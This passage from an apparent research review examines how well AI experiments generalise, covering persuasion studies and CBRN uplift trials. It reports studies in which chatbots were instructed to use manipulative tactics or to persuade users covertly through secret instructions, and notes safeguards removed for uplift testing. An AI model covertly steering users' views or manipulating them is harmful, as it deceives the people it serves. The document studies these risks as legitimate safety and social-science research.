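Psychologists have tested whether results hold across settings by comparing laboratory and field studies of the same topic. A 1999 review by Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman covered 38 topics from 21 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others) and found a lot of agreement. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) made 217 such comparisons, drawn from 82 meta-analyses, and found less consistent agreement. Laboratory results predicted field results most reliably in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work. Social psychology results changed direction between the laboratory and the field most often.

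Part of the reason is that social psychology reports more small effects, and even a small disturbance can reverse the sign of a small effect, according to the British Psychological Society's account of Mitchell's work. Results also varied within fields. Studies of how people evaluate others' performance carried over less well than other workplace research, and the society notes that laboratory findings on gender differences were particularly unlikely to hold up.

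The meta-analyses behind this ranking predate chatbots by a decade or more, so it can't be applied directly to AI experiments. But persuasion studies closely resemble social psychology, with modest effects on attitudes, and their results may differ much more between a survey and the field than between one panel and another. Uplift trials on ordinary work tasks are more like the research whose results held up elsewhere. Trust experiments could resemble either group, because judging whether an AI system's advice is good is partly a performance evaluation.

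### Why AI experiments may be harder cases

The groups in the 27 pairs were demographic. For an AI experiment, the more worrying traits are familiarity with chatbots, trust in AI, and language. Online panels are probably unusual in all three, and each could plausibly change the effect. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may have learned to discount its confident tone, or may be in the habit of believing it. People who distrust AI may resist any argument it makes. A person reading in a second language may miss a weak step in an argument, or lose patience with a long one.

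Suppose that 40% of the public use a chatbot weekly, compared with the 63% found on Prolific, and that a conversation moves weekly users by 0.40 SD and everyone else by 0.20 SD. The average effect is then 0.326 SD on Prolific and 0.28 SD in the public, so the panel overstates it by about 16%. That error is fairly modest, given that the effect on weekly users is double the effect on everyone else. Familiarity with chatbots would have to change the effect a great deal, or reverse it in some people, before the error changed a decision.

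Language is worse, because a study that requires fluent English provides no estimate at all for people without it.

There is also reason to expect effects to vary more across people when the treatment is a conversation. In a traditional survey experiment, everyone in the treated group reads the same text, but in a conversation, participants' messages affect the replies they get. Someone who asks for evidence may get statistics, while someone who keeps typing "ok" may get a long monologue. Participants' traits can therefore change both what they read and how they respond to it.

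*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro, offers some evidence for this. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and had another model look for those tactics in its replies. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies to real participants and 64.5% of replies to simulated ones, which were language models playing the part of a user. Akbulut and colleagues think the two kinds of participant behaved differently in conversation. However, the researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person was involved, so some of the gap may come from the prompting.

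Akbulut and colleagues also asked people about their skill with AI and their attitude to it, which is needed to test two of the three traits, but they asked after the conversation. A pleasant or irritating exchange with a chatbot may change how a participant answers, which would make the answers partly a result of the treatment. To learn whether trust in AI changes an effect, a researcher needs to measure trust before the treatment, preferably some days before, so that the questions don't reveal the study's purpose.

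### A manipulation study in three countries

In the DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues introduced a method for testing AI models for harmful manipulation and tried it in nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics and three countries. They recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

- On public policy, participants considered one of three proposals from their own country. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaigning organisation.
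- On finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and stake a real bonus on their strategy.
- On health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of the bonus for a trial supply.

The organisations, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

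About a third of the participants had a conversation of at least five turns with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive and was not told to manipulate. The rest turned over cards with written arguments. Everyone rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or cards. Because the cards were also one-sided, the experiment compares the chatbots' persuasive effect with that of one-sided written arguments. It would probably have found larger effects if the comparison group had read nothing.

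Akbulut and colleagues counted a view as strengthened if the person moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already favoured. People who started against the model's goal counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. The table gives odds ratios for all three countries together. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't, and a ratio above 1 means the chatbot worked better than the cards. The first figure in each cell is for the model instructed to manipulate, and the second is for the model without that instruction. An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

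| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Signed petition or asked for adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

The topic made a large difference. In finance, 49% of those who talked to the manipulative model strengthened their view, against 17% of those who read the cards. In health, the chatbot did barely better than the cards, and when it wasn't told to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening views. The health cards may partly explain this, since they were presented as reviews by other users and changed more minds than the cards on other topics.

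Results also differed by country, with at least two of the three countries having significantly different rates on each of the 12 outcomes (four for each topic). India differed from the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the United States and the United Kingdom differed in only 5 of the 12 that the paper tabulates. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views and to donate. Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their views on policy and health, but more likely to sign, ask for an adviser or give up money. In finance, India differed from both other countries on every outcome except changing sides, where it differed significantly only from the United States.

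Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings about manipulation in one place do not necessarily generalise to another. That may be true, but these tests don't establish it, because each one combines people who talked to the chatbot with people who read the cards. If 50% of people in one country signed a petition after talking to the chatbot and 40% after reading the cards, and the figures in another country were 30% and 20%, the chatbot would add ten percentage points in both. Yet with two-thirds of participants in the chatbot groups, the overall rates would be about 47% and 27%, a large and significant difference. The Indian results could reflect a greater willingness to sign things and a lower tendency to give extreme ratings, whether the arguments came from the chatbot or the cards.

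The right test is whether the gap between chatbot and cards differs between countries. Akbulut and colleagues plan to release their data, so others could run this test, but the result probably wouldn't be very precise. Across the three countries, the chatbots raised petition signing by about 6 percentage points. With a little over 1,000 people per country on this topic, the margin of error on a difference in that effect between India and the United Kingdom would be almost nine points either way. Even if the effect were twice as large in one country as in the other, the test would probably miss the difference. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues likewise found in *Many Labs 2* that a sample big enough to detect an effect can be far too small to compare it between places.

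### Voters in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot can change how people feel about a candidate, a question that is fairly easy to ask in different countries. Their paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, reports experiments around three national elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that the model was told to stay respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Similar experiments followed in Canada and Poland around their 2025 elections. More than 5,800 people took part across the three countries, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, and another 500 discussed a Massachusetts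 ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

The model shifted preferences towards the candidate it promoted by more than video advertisements typically do. The Canadian and Polish results were in the same direction as the American ones. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the shift remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later.

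This is better evidence of generalisation than the DeepMind comparison, because Lin and colleagues randomly assigned the candidate that the model supported. Within each country, people who heard the case for one candidate are compared with people who heard the case for the other, so national habits in answering surveys largely cancel out. The repeats also changed the candidates, the party system and the stage of the campaign, as well as the participants. An effect that persists across all these changes is unlikely to depend on traits peculiar to American panel members.

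However, the repeats are mainly evidence of the effect's direction. They are weaker evidence of its size in a fourth country, where the model may have less information about the candidates or voters may already have firmer opinions. Participants in all three experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and repeating the same design in more countries would not remove that artificial feature.

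### What else changes at the border

Researchers who move an experiment to another country nearly always change several things besides the participants' culture, sometimes because keeping them the same would be worse. A difference in results between countries may therefore have causes other than culture.

In these studies, the tasks differed between countries as well as the participants. Akbulut and colleagues asked Indian participants about matters such as reforming farm subsidies, because a British policy would have meant little to them. They also changed the investment task. The safe fund in the British and American version might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the Indian version might gain 12% and lose 5%. These are sensible adaptations to local conditions, but they mean that Indian participants faced a different choice. Lin and colleagues could not have held the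 issue constant, since each country had its own candidates.

Language can also distort comparisons between countries. A translated question may be milder or blunter than the original, and a model may produce better arguments in English than in Polish. Using English everywhere avoids translation but can skew the sample. The Indian materials that Akbulut and colleagues publish are in English, which only a minority of Indians read comfortably, so their Indian sample probably resembles British and American panel members more than a cross-section of India would. If so, the true differences between the countries could be larger than the ones they found.

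Local panels also differ in how they recruit and in how much experience their members have with studies. One country's panel may consist largely of people who have done many studies, while another's may consist of newcomers who believe the cover story. That would matter in the DeepMind study, where the behavioural measures worked only if participants believed an invented charity was real.

Finally, participants in different countries may treat a bonus differently. The policy bonus was $3, £3 or ₹180. At market exchange rates, ₹180 is about $2, but it buys a good deal more in India than $2 buys in the United States. Without knowing participants' incomes, it's hard to say whether giving up 40% of the bonus is a larger or smaller sacrifice in India. Some participants may also have suspected that a generous answer would please whoever approves their pay. Indian participants gave up money more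 often on policy and health even though their views moved less, as one would expect if giving up money reflected something other than persuasion.

Researchers could cheaply separate some of these explanations by varying the relevant factors within a country. For example, they could give half of an Indian sample the British fund figures, or run the study on two Indian panels. If results differ as much between two panels in one country as between countries, culture is probably not the explanation.

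### Which findings have a second population

The table sets out how far some of the AI experiments described so far reach beyond their first group of participants.

| Question | Who took part | What the experiments leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Can a chatbot change preferences between candidates? (Lin and colleagues) | People in the US, Canada and Poland | Countries outside North America and Europe |
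| Does a one-sided chatbot change views more than one-sided cards? (Akbulut and colleagues) | Crowd workers in the US, UK and India | Whether the chatbot's advantage differs by country |
| Can AI persuade people to take political action? (Hackenburg and colleagues) | UK Prolific members in both experiments, many of them probably the same people | Any other country or panel |
| Do people trust an assistant that is consistently wrong? (Jones and colleagues) | US psychology students, then US Prolific members | Other countries, and professionals at work |
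| How do people defend a network against an AI attacker? (Aref and colleagues) | 80 Mechanical Turk workers from four countries | Differences between countries, for which the sample is too small |

Persuasion on political questions has the widest coverage. Besides the work in the table, an earlier British project by Hackenburg and others used more than 77,000 surveys to test 19 models on about 700 issues. It covers treatments and topics very well, but only in one country. Lin and colleagues cover far fewer issues but three electorates, so each project provides some of what the other lacks.

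Jones and colleagues moved from students to an online panel, but their Prolific experiment also paired participants with each other, which the student experiments did not. If the results had differed, nobody could have told whether the new sample or the pairing was responsible. A clean repeat changes only the sample, as in the 27 pairs, and takes little work when the software already exists. Red-teaming exercises also need repeats in other languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

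Even the successful replications mostly moved from one group of survey-takers to another. Hartman and Jessee, in *Generalizing Experimental Results*, point out that the national samples used in older comparisons, however carefully selected, also consist of people who agreed to answer surveys. People who refuse are missing from both samples, so we can't learn about them from even a perfect match between the two. They may be important for AI research, because someone who won't answer a stranger's questions online might also be slow to confide in a chatbot, or might be too busy for surveys and glad to have a chatbot read things for them.

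## Persuasion studies: assigned conversations and ordinary use

### The usual design

Most studies of AI persuasion follow the same steps. Researchers recruit people from an online panel and ask how much they agree with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some participants to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position. The rest talk to a chatbot about a nonpolitical topic or have no conversation. Everyone rates the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

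Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design with 76,977 British adults from Prolific. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages and could exchange up to ten. Pay didn't depend on how long they continued, yet conversations lasted seven rounds and nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points. In a direct test with an earlier version, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

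Models told to rely on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The most persuasive models and prompts also tended to produce more false claims.

All these figures describe people who had set aside time for a paid study and accepted the topic they were given. The seven rounds suggest that participants didn't mind the conversation once it had started, but are no evidence that anyone would have started it unprompted. Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary engagement perhaps the most important limit on what their results mean for the real world.

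### AI against expert persuaders

A large persuasive effect from AI in a survey would be less worrying if any competent person could match it. To test this, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people compete to change the minds of the same British participants, who weren't told which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The best in each of these groups could win up to £1,000.

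| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a Prolific tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

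This limits where the result is likely to apply. A paid participant will usually read a 300-word reply, but someone answering a campaign's text message on a phone may not. The canvassers were also used to talking to people rather than typing, and the platform stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text. The experiment is good evidence about long typed conversations between strangers, but much weaker evidence about doorstep conversations, phone calls or messages from friends.

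### From opinions to actions

Concern about AI persuasion is mostly about behaviour, such as voting or giving money. In the two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked with an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition, which required entering their name and email address on a website. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by 4.9% of participants' bonus.

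So AI conversations can change behaviour as well as ratings, at least when the action takes little effort and comes minutes after the conversation. However, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

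A correlation based on eight or 15 data points is very imprecise; with eight, a true correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with the result. The strategies also differed little in how much they increased signing (16.2 to 23.7 points), which makes a relationship harder to detect. The better evidence for a real difference is that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who did. A chatbot that gets sympathisers to act could have a large political effect but show little effect in a study that measures only opinions.

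Opinion studies therefore can't reliably rank AI systems by their effect on behaviour. A developer who used opinion ratings to choose which model needed stricter safeguards might choose the wrong one.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. The usual persuasion study measures only acceptance, because the researchers make sure everyone receives the message.

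Chen and colleagues first measured acceptance in two experiments on Prolific. In one, a chatbot arguing that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. In the other, which covered three issues, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

They then estimated the cost of reaching people. The cost of persuading one voter is the cost of one exposure divided by its effect. For example, if a conversation costs $3.68 to arrange and raises support by 5 percentage points, each additional supporter costs $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74.

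| Method | Cost per exposure | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because Chen and colleagues made different assumptions about how much of each one's survey effect would carry over to ordinary life. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what percentage of the video's survey effect would remain if it ran as an advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest answer for the advertisement but assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole survey effect.

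With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any version of the chatbot. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost between about $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and say the Prolific participants engaged with the chatbot more than the people who came from Meta did. The ranking in the table therefore depends almost entirely on an untested assumption about external validity.

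Field research on campaigns suggests that persuasion effects could realistically be much smaller in ordinary use than in assigned conversations. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and concluded that contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections.

The more solid finding in the cost exercise is that few people wanted to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (under 1%) sent it at least two messages. Prolific supplied willing participants, but a campaign that reached all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American members would gain only about 5,500 votes.

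### An eight-week field experiment

Companies that run popular chatbots don't have this recruitment problem, because users come to them. Such a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to favour one side whenever a suitable topic came up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice, file uploads and a phone version. The default model was DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them completed a first survey and enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences so that the new chatbot would feel familiar. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used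 to the platform, and earned money for tasks such as planning a trip.

Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups.

- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the unmodified chatbot throughout.
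- The overt group (632 people) also used the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The researchers chose basic income to give the covert chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Most Americans have heard little about basic income from politicians, so their opinions are probably not very firm. The topic is also relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. The chatbot could raise it at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted. Participants chose what to talk about, and received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

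Suitable openings were rarer than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to every user's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention, although mentions still occurred in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

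The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, while the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert effect was barely statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test, and the 1-point shift could easily be chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing.

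Both figures come from the same pool of participants, who were randomly assigned to groups, so differences in who took part can't explain the tenfold gap. This is unusually direct evidence that the setting of a persuasion study can matter much more than its sample. None of the comparisons between panels and national samples described earlier found a difference close to tenfold.

The participants were still a selected group. Fewer than one in a thousand invitees enrolled, and those in the experiment were more Democratic than registered voters in the three states (52% vs. 39%) and more likely to have voted in 2024 (83% vs. 72%). Both effects, and the ratio between them, could differ in another population.

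### Splitting the gap into two parts

The covert chatbot could have failed because few people received its message, or because the message was weak. The experiment allows a rough separation of the two, using the relation

effect of being assigned = (extra share of people exposed) × (effect on those exposed)

Assignment to the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. This figure is lower than the 60% above because some mentions of basic income did not really argue for or against it. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 SD on the people exposed.

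The overt conversation was therefore about ten times as effective for two reasons:

0.36 / 0.034 ≈ (0.068 / 0.034) × (0.36 / 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5

Limited exposure explains a factor of about 2 in the gap between the overt and covert effects, and the weaker message explains a factor of about 5. If everyone in the covert group had seen the argument, the effect would have doubled to 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. If exposure had stayed the same but the message had been as powerful as the overt conversation, the effect would have been about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36).

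The factor of 2 is fairly certain because the researchers had the conversation logs. The factor of 5 is much less certain because the 95% confidence interval for the effect on exposed people runs from 0 to 0.136 SD, so the true factor could be as low as 2.6 or far higher than 5. The calculation also assumes that the secret instructions affected opinions only through conversations that counted as exposure. If passing mentions also had some effect, the figure of 0.068 SD overstates the effect of exposure.

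"Weaker message" also covers several things, including length and timing. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation, whereas many in the covert group had seen their last argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. These people were not a random subset, so the comparison is only suggestive, but fading over time could account for a good part of the factor of 5.

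In a pilot on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to stress the benefits for mental health or to be balanced. Opinions differed by 0.17 SD between the two groups. The persuasion was covert, as in the main experiment, but the researchers had chosen the topic, so the chatbot could devote a whole conversation to it. The issue and the comparison group differed from those in the main experiment, but the result suggests that hiding the purpose doesn't by itself make persuasion fail.

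The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would offer. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their opinions moved no further. This is weak evidence that exposure hardly matters, because if every such conversation had the same small effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, which is too little for this experiment to detect.

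Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the reach of online content varies far more than its persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The decomposition seems to contradict this, because it attributes more of the gap to the message than to exposure. But the researchers had raised exposure with payments and suggested topics, and the calculation counts anyone who saw one argument as fully exposed. Part of the factor of 5 is therefore a difference in how much persuasion people received.

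### A rough comparison with Prolific

Before the field experiment, Velez and colleagues tested the two models on 1,000 Prolific members, who each had one conversation about basic income or an unrelated topic. DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD. The overt conversation in the field experiment moved registered voters by 0.36 SD, so Prolific members seem to have been about twice as easy to persuade.

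That is possible, but the comparison is rough because more than the sample changed. By the time of the overt conversation, the voters had used the platform for about three months and had answered a question about basic income almost every week, which may have settled their views. The Prolific members had no such earlier exposure. The SDs of the two samples may also differ. The Prolific estimates are imprecise too. The confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from about 0.37 to 0.75 SD, and its lower end is just above the voters' result.

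A proper test would give both groups the same conversation at the same time, with no previous surveys. Even if the whole difference were due to the sample, it would be a factor of about 2, much smaller than the difference between covert and overt persuasion.

### What a company could do differently

The field experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. Participants were paid to use the chatbot, the home page steered them towards economics, and few people had strong views on the issue. A chatbot would have fewer chances to persuade people on other political subjects. On the researchers' platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

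In other ways, the study limited how persuasive the chatbot could be. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and a filter removed some mentions that seemed forced. The arguments against basic income often began by acknowledging its benefits. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, using a second model to pick the replies it predicted would be most persuasive added 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. A company could also select biased sources for the chatbot to cite, continue for years, or slant answers across many subjects at once. Finally, participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which may have made them more guarded.

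A more aggressive company would run a greater risk of detection. Even with the restrained instructions, the covert group rated the platform as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it (differences of 0.11 to 0.13 SD). Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that covert persuasion would drive users away. The evidence is limited, because the covert group did not send significantly fewer messages. But they were paid to keep using the chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show whether dissatisfied users would leave.

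The experiment covers one issue, one platform and eight weeks. It is strong evidence that brief, occasional remarks have little effect, and weaker evidence about any bolder form of covert persuasion.

### How long the effects last

Most persuasion studies measure opinion within minutes of the conversation. When researchers have followed up with participants, they have found that much of the effect had faded.

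| Conversation | Effect at first | Later effect | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD, then 0.03 SD | 3 weeks, then 9 weeks |
| College tuition (Chen and colleagues) | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 0.21 | 5 weeks |
| British political issues, GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | Full effect | 36–42% of it | 1 month |
| British policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, expert comparison) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |

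Around half of the persuasive effect remains after a month and little after several months, although the studies differ in issue, model and measure. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the human persuaders' effect was undetectable by the follow-up, as were the effects of both AI and canvassers on donations. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second follow-up because the first covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the 0.36 SD effect of the overt conversation lasted.

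Some of the effect lasts for months, which suggests that participants were not merely being polite to the researchers or clicking carelessly. People doing either would have little reason to give the same answer half a year later. But the rest of the effect fades, so a survey taken right after the conversation overstates the effect on an election several months away. To predict the effect on a vote, researchers would need to know how often people talk to chatbots about politics and how close to the vote they do it.

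### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week that autumn. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of people who have an election conversation at some point may be much higher. Someone who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks, each with a 0.51% chance of being about elections, would have about a one-in-three chance of having at least one election conversation. The true share of people is probably lower than a third, because some users raise politics repeatedly and others never do. Those who raise it may also be the most politically engaged, whose opinions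 tend to be the hardest to change.

These conversations matter more than the autumn figures suggest because of their timing. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The share about elections had therefore risen roughly tenfold on the day when a change of opinion would have the least time to fade before people voted.

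Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found the same preference for information over recommendations. All of these figures come from conversations with Claude, and people who use other chatbots may behave differently.

### Where assigned conversations remain informative

The field experiment shows that the usual design overstates what a chatbot would achieve with occasional covert remarks. But a campaign can also openly start a conversation by text message, and campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold such conversations with voters. For a voter who replies and keeps reading, this is fairly close to an assigned conversation. The remaining uncertainty is how many voters will do that, and a campaign can easily measure reply rates.

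Small effects can also matter when they reach many people. Suppose a third of the voters in a two-candidate race use the same chatbot, and it raises support for one candidate among them by 1 percentage point. That candidate's share of the vote would rise by a third of a point and the margin by two-thirds of a point, enough to change the result of a very close election. The 1-point figure comes from the covert chatbot's estimated effect on opinions about basic income, which was too imprecise to rule out zero. Opinions about candidates in a prominent race are probably firmer than those about basic income.

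Less prominent contests may be the greater concern. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help comparing the options, or choosing one, in judicial races and ballot measures. These users bring up the subject themselves, probably have no firm opinion, and may act on the answer within hours. A chatbot with a hidden preference would have far more opportunity to argue for it there than it had in a conversation about someone's household budget. The result from an assigned conversation may therefore be a better guide to its influence than the 0.034 SD from the field experiment.

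## Uplift trials: recruits in place of attackers

Weapons uplift trials use recruits who, as far as anyone knows, are not attackers, so any conclusion about attackers depends on how the recruits differ from them. This is less of a problem in persuasion studies, whose participants belong to the public being studied.

### Why attackers don't take part

Researchers have no list of the people who would use an AI system to build a weapon, and those people have good reason to avoid being identified. Some will form the intention only later, perhaps because an AI system has made the project look feasible. Convicted attackers are easier to find, but it's hard to imagine an ethics board letting researchers give them an unrestricted model and ask them to plan a weapon. They would also represent only the attackers who get caught.

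There are very few attackers in any case. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, cites a database that includes 89 plots in which someone apparently meant to release a biological agent, 23 of which led to the use of one. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, so a trial that recruited one person from each of the 89 plots would be smaller than the median study.

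Researchers recruit students, professionals and subject experts instead of real attackers, mostly through partner organisations, social media and targeted outreach. Paskov and colleagues warn that these recruits' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries. Cost further limits who can take part, and one practitioner who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Researchers also sometimes choose smaller, more carefully selected samples to reduce noise and dropouts. Only three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000 participants.

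### Who has written the plans

In a planning trial, participants write a plan for making or obtaining a weapon, and experts grade it. Nobody carries the plan out. (Two other 2026 studies, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had novices do laboratory work and computer-based tasks.)

The best-known early planning trials date from 2024 and found little uplift. As Gupta and colleagues summarise them, the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from summer 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students with and without GPT-4, and found at most a mild improvement that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.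 The models in both trials are now several generations old.

Anthropic got a different result with its Claude 4 models. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people, contracted through SepalAI and Mercor, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's.

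Anthropic attributes the difference between its result and RAND's to better models. That is probably most of the explanation, but the two trials also used different participants and graders, and RAND's teams used models that sometimes refused to help.

Developers ran several more planning trials in 2026. The table includes one by Reflection AI, an American developer, which described it in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Anthropic results come from system cards, documents that a developer publishes about the testing of a new model.

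| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April | PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise: 12 with the model, 10 with an older model, 6 with the internet only | On average, 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18 with the new model and 6.6 with the older one; no complete protocol |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, June | Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | Teams reported moderate-to-high uplift on most steps; every plan had critical gaps |
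| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, June | PhD chemists: 7 with the model, 3 with the internet only | Moderate uplift overall |
| Gupta and colleagues, Amazon model, July | 527 people with little technical training | Material uplift for radiological plans, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones |
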